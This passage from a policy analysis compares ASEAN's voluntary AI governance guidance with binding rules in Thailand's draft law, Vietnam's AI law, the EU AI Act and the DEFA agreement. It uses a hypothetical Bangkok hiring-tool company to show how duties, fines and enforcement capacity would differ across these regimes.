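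The Thai draft does not list hiring among its high-risk fields, so unless a decree added it, the company would not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Two other provisions could still affect the company. The draft prohibits AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data, which might cover a tool that marked down everyone from certain provinces. The rule on liability without negligence also appears to cover AI in general. A rejected applicant could use it, but would still have to show that the software had caused a loss, which is difficult without knowing how it scored them. If the employer were a Thai ministry, it would have to follow ETDA's guideline once that was approved, even without the new law.

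The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated tools for matching and ranking job candidates as high-risk. In a similar case, the Commission says the Act's exceptions for listed systems don't apply, because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. The Bangkok company is the provider and the German retailer is the deployer. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns that the Act may also directly cover a foreign company that uses such a tool to assess candidates based in the EU, even if the company sells nothing there.

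If the company puts the tool on the European market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if it substantially modifies the tool after that date. A company that sells early and changes little could therefore avoid these duties for years. But the prohibitions already apply, and a version that judged applicants' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

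If the company first sold the tool in 2028 and ignored the duties, the maximum fine would depend on its size. With a worldwide turnover of €10 million, it would count as a small or medium-sized company, and its fine would be capped at the lower of the two limits, 3% of turnover, which is €300,000. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. The Thai maximum of 5 million baht, well under €200,000, would apply to both.

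A company that complied with the EU AI Act would already have much of the documentation that a Thai regulator might later require. Law360 makes the same point about European companies that move into Southeast Asia. But until Thailand passes its law and a decree covers recruitment, the company could use the EU checks for German applicants and leave them out of the version it uses in Bangkok.

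## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Under the ASEAN Guide, the Bangkok company could rate its hiring tool as low-risk and let the software reject applicants by itself. The dispute between voluntary guidance and binding rules depends on how many companies would do this, whether separate national rules drift apart, and whether governments could enforce stricter rules.

### Following guidance without a penalty

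In 2024, Chaichana argued for waiting, partly because start-ups preferred to regulate themselves. Ballogan thinks voluntary guidance has already left oversight uneven. There appears to be no published count of the organisations that use the ASEAN Guide, and no study of whether it changed how they work.

The closest evidence that organisations follow the Guide comes from its own use cases. In an essay on the site LawTech.Asia, Huang and Lee cite two of them, Aboitiz Group in the Philippines and Singapore's Smart Nation Group, as concrete examples of internal governance. But because the cases appeared in the Guide, they describe what these organisations were doing before it came out. They show that some large organisations govern AI without a legal duty to do so, but not that they follow the Guide.

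The Guide is harder for small firms to follow. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, an analysis published four months after the Guide, gives companies two reasons to follow it voluntarily: avoiding damage to their reputation and gaining an edge in foreign markets. But she notes that companies also need technical, risk and compliance staff, and the cost per employee is highest for the smallest firms. One full-time compliance officer is 5% of the workforce in a company of 20 people and 0.05% in a company of 2,000. Nguyen, in *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN*, suggests temporary tax breaks or matching grants to offset this disadvantage. Nguyen's account of the obstacles draws on Fong's, so it does not add independent evidence.

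The US-ASEAN Business Council favours voluntary rules, but two years after the Guide's launch it still thought governments had work to do on it. Its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written with ASEAN's business advisory council in the Philippines, lists the need to put the Guide into operation among the gaps holding back AI in the region. ETDA also seems to have some doubt about voluntary compliance, since it would have less reason to make its guidelines compulsory if Thai ministries were already following them.

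That proposal could provide the missing evidence. Researchers could count how many Thai state agencies and private companies have a written risk assessment for each AI system they use, then count again a year after the guidelines become compulsory for the agencies. If the agencies improved sharply and the companies barely changed, the legal duty would probably explain the difference. Researchers would need to compare the changes, not just the final totals, because ministries and companies start from different positions. They can still make the first count because the government has not yet approved the proposal.

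Vietnam offers a similar comparison. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026), Vietnam's science ministry issued an ethics framework on 10 March. The framework binds state agencies and public service providers, but the ministry only encourages foreign organisations to apply it.

### Keeping national rules compatible

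Huang and Lee argue that the two ASEAN guides give governments a common starting point, which each can adapt to its own laws. They expect the shared concepts to make national rules easier to connect. Huang heads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, though she and Lee wrote in a personal capacity.

Hazremi Hamid, who works on AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat, is more worried. He told Gonzalez, in *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?*, that different approaches let companies and even states "exploit the weakest regulatory environments" and lead to "lowest-common-denominator standards". He regards this fragmentation as the region's most consequential risk and notes that only eight members have data protection laws. But he also wants each government to adjust its rules to domestic conditions, so he largely agrees with Ballogan about the problem and with ETDA about the solution.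 He gave no example of a company that had moved to escape stricter rules.

The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* sorts ten ASEAN members by how far their AI policies had developed by December 2025. It does not cover Timor-Leste, the eleventh member.

| Stage | Members | Policies in place |
|---|---|---|
| Established framework | Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam | Voluntary guidelines in Malaysia and Singapore, a binding law in Vietnam |
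| Advanced discussions | Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand | AI strategies, at an early stage of implementation |
| Ongoing discussions | Brunei, Cambodia, Laos | No final AI strategy, though Brunei has a voluntary guide |
| Beginning discussions | Myanmar | No comprehensive AI policy |

The stages measure how developed a country's policy is, but are little help in judging whether it fits with its neighbours' policies. Singapore and Vietnam are both in the top row, although Singapore relies on guidance and Vietnam on law. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from the regional economic research institute ERIA, attributes fragmentation to only six members having explicit AI strategies. But if the other four wrote strategies that took different approaches, the fragmentation would get worse.

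Brunei is the best example of the ASEAN Guide's possible influence on a government. In June 2024 Fong found no AI governance policy there. Brunei has since issued a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which has the same title as ASEAN's. The OECD says its principles are in line with ASEAN's discussions. Similarities elsewhere are weaker evidence, because Singapore published its first framework in 2019 and Thailand published its ethics guideline in 2022, both before the ASEAN Guide.

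Vietnam took a different approach and adopted a dedicated, binding AI law in late 2025. In September of that year, NBR, a US research institute that studies Asia, had reported that no ASEAN member had one. The OECD describes the law as inspired by the EU AI Act, with a similar classification by risk but more emphasis on national sovereignty and control over data and infrastructure. The law also provides for a sandbox and a fund to develop AI.

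A foreign supplier of a high-risk system needs a local contact point in Vietnam. If the system must also pass a mandatory conformity check, the supplier needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. If Vietnam treated the Bangkok company's hiring tool as high-risk, the company would have to meet these requirements even if it had followed the ASEAN Guide in full. A Vietnamese company selling to Thailand would face a similar requirement under the Thai draft.

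The Vietnamese law and the Thai draft both sort AI by risk. But both governments drew on the EU's framework, so the ASEAN guides explain little of this similarity.

Data rules differ more widely. The OECD finds that Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have laws consistent with letting data cross borders with safeguards. Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam are more restrictive, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have not yet adopted rules on this. The Bangkok company might therefore satisfy Vietnam's AI law and still have trouble sending Vietnamese applicants' CVs to its servers in Thailand.

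To find out whether voluntary guidance keeps rules compatible, researchers would have to follow one product through several countries and record which tests and documents each regulator accepted from another. If the company had to repeat most of the tests and paperwork, the shared principles would have done little for interoperability. Testing Hamid's warning would take different evidence, such as companies moving a service to a country with weaker rules after its neighbour tightened its own. Vietnam's law gives researchers a first chance to look for such moves.

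### What DEFA adds

ASEAN's members signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and says its common rules cover AI, among other subjects. It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027, but national ratification could delay that. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld before the signing that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, which Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI) reprinted from the World Economic Forum, also treats ratification as a step after signing.

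A binding treaty can still contain clauses that nobody can enforce. The OECD calls a commitment "hard" if a country is obliged to comply with it and "soft" if other parties cannot enforce it. By September 2025 Singapore was the only ASEAN member that had signed trade agreements with AI provisions. It had signed five, and the AI provisions in all of them were soft.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) predicted that DEFA would "require" shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. But JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, concluded before the signing that its provisions on emerging technologies set up cooperation and sharing of good practice but "lack binding obligations". Hamid said negotiators were writing the ASEAN Guide's seven principles into the provisions. That is consistent with either view, because a treaty can oblige governments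 to apply a principle or merely ask them to promote it.

JETRO's reading is more likely to be right, because it is the later of the two and matches the pattern of Singapore's agreements. After the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, mentioned early projects on digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but none specific to AI. Other parts of DEFA may be stricter. CEIAS, a Central European research institute, found in a preliminary analysis that DEFA was more detailed, and in places more restrictive, than the large Asia-Pacific trade pact RCEP. The wording of the signed AI provisions would show whether one member can hold another to them.

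DEFA also lets countries that are ready start an initiative and others join later, so a single reluctant government need not hold up an individual project. But if the more advanced members connect their systems first, the gap between them and the rest could widen before it narrows.

### The capacity to enforce

Ballogan proposes technical help and longer deadlines for weak regulators, while ETDA argues that training and practical tools matter more than a regional law. Most of the evidence on capacity is what people said in meetings.

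In 2024, the research programme AI Singapore held a meeting in Bangkok with people from industry, government and academia. Orlowski records in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1* that participants worried Thailand would copy European law without adapting it, as they felt it had with data protection. One complained, in Orlowski's paraphrase, that Thailand was acting like a rich country before it had become one. They also feared that a law could be too strict on paper and too weak in practice if officials did not enforce it, or enforced it against only some companies. Large technology companies often have more resources than the governments that regulate them. Participants also doubted that Thai decision-makers would be willing to enforce any AI laws they passed.

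These are informed opinions, and the record does not include regulators' budgets, staff numbers or cases. The discussion took place two years before ETDA published its current draft. The discussion supports Chaichana's view that rules should suit the country, but the doubts about enforcement are awkward for ETDA, which is drafting a law.

In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a report from Brookings and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) drew on a broader set of discussions at six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025. They found that governments across the region share several problems in managing AI risks, including poor data, weak cybersecurity and limited capacity. They call the region's diversity a "double-edged sword" for cooperation and recommend that ASEAN harmonise approaches without enforcing uniform rules. Their report is also based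 on expert judgement and does not test whether regulators can enforce a law.

According to the OECD, Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.5 in Malaysia and roughly 0.2 in Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines. These figures cover whole economies, not just regulators, but regulators have to recruit from the same pool as other employers. A Thai agency hiring people to examine high-risk systems would have far fewer candidates, relative to the size of the workforce, than its Singaporean counterpart.

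The shortage does not by itself favour voluntary guidance, because companies need skilled people to carry out the ASEAN Guide's risk assessments, and Fong warns that they may not find them. ASEAN's roadmap for responsible AI, covering 2025 to 2030, sorts members into three levels of maturity and suggests actions for each. Hamid sees it as a way to narrow the gap. Chua and colleagues report that, as of mid-2025, ASEAN had released the roadmap but not endorsed or implemented it.

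The capacity a government needs also depends on which duties it must enforce. Checking the data and design of every high-risk system takes more specialists than enforcing a ban on a few practices or a duty to report serious incidents. A study of how Thailand has enforced its data protection law could show what its regulators can manage. It would record how many complaints they received and investigated, how long cases took, and whether penalties reached state bodies and large foreign companies as well as small local ones. Vietnam's AI law will eventually provide similar evidence.

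### National laws built on shared principles

ETDA is drafting a binding law for Thailand while arguing that the region does not need a single law, and the two positions are compatible. ASEAN could agree on what a bias test for hiring software should include, and Thailand and Vietnam could each make the test compulsory and set their own pass mark and fines. The Bangkok company would then run the test once and submit the result in both countries. Regulators short of specialists could also use another country's test results and concentrate on their own decisions.

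The US-ASEAN Business Council supports a version of this, a "non-binding regional approach" that guides domestic regulation. But it wants governments to look first at existing rules for sectors such as finance and health, and to add duties only where AI creates new risks. Even if governments agree on shared principles, following the Council's advice could leave them with much less binding law than Vietnam has adopted.

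The two sides still disagree about countries that pass no law. Suppose a company in Myanmar offered a service that made fraudulent deepfakes of people in Thailand. The Thai draft would formally apply, and a Thai court could order internet providers to block the service. But Thai officials could not search the company's offices or make it hand over records. They would need help from Myanmar's authorities, and voluntary principles do not oblige those authorities to give it. A short regional agreement on investigating serious cases would address the problem while imposing far fewer duties than an ASEAN version of the EU AI Act.

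ASEAN's current plans are more modest. The Business Council's paper refers to a proposed declaration on responsible AI for the Philippines' year as chair, whereas Ballogan had hoped for the start of a binding agreement. VOV's *DEFA sắp được ký kết* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the region's economic officials called for a common policy on the responsible use of AI. Singapore takes over as chair in 2027, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said it will work to align approaches to AI governance across the region, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).
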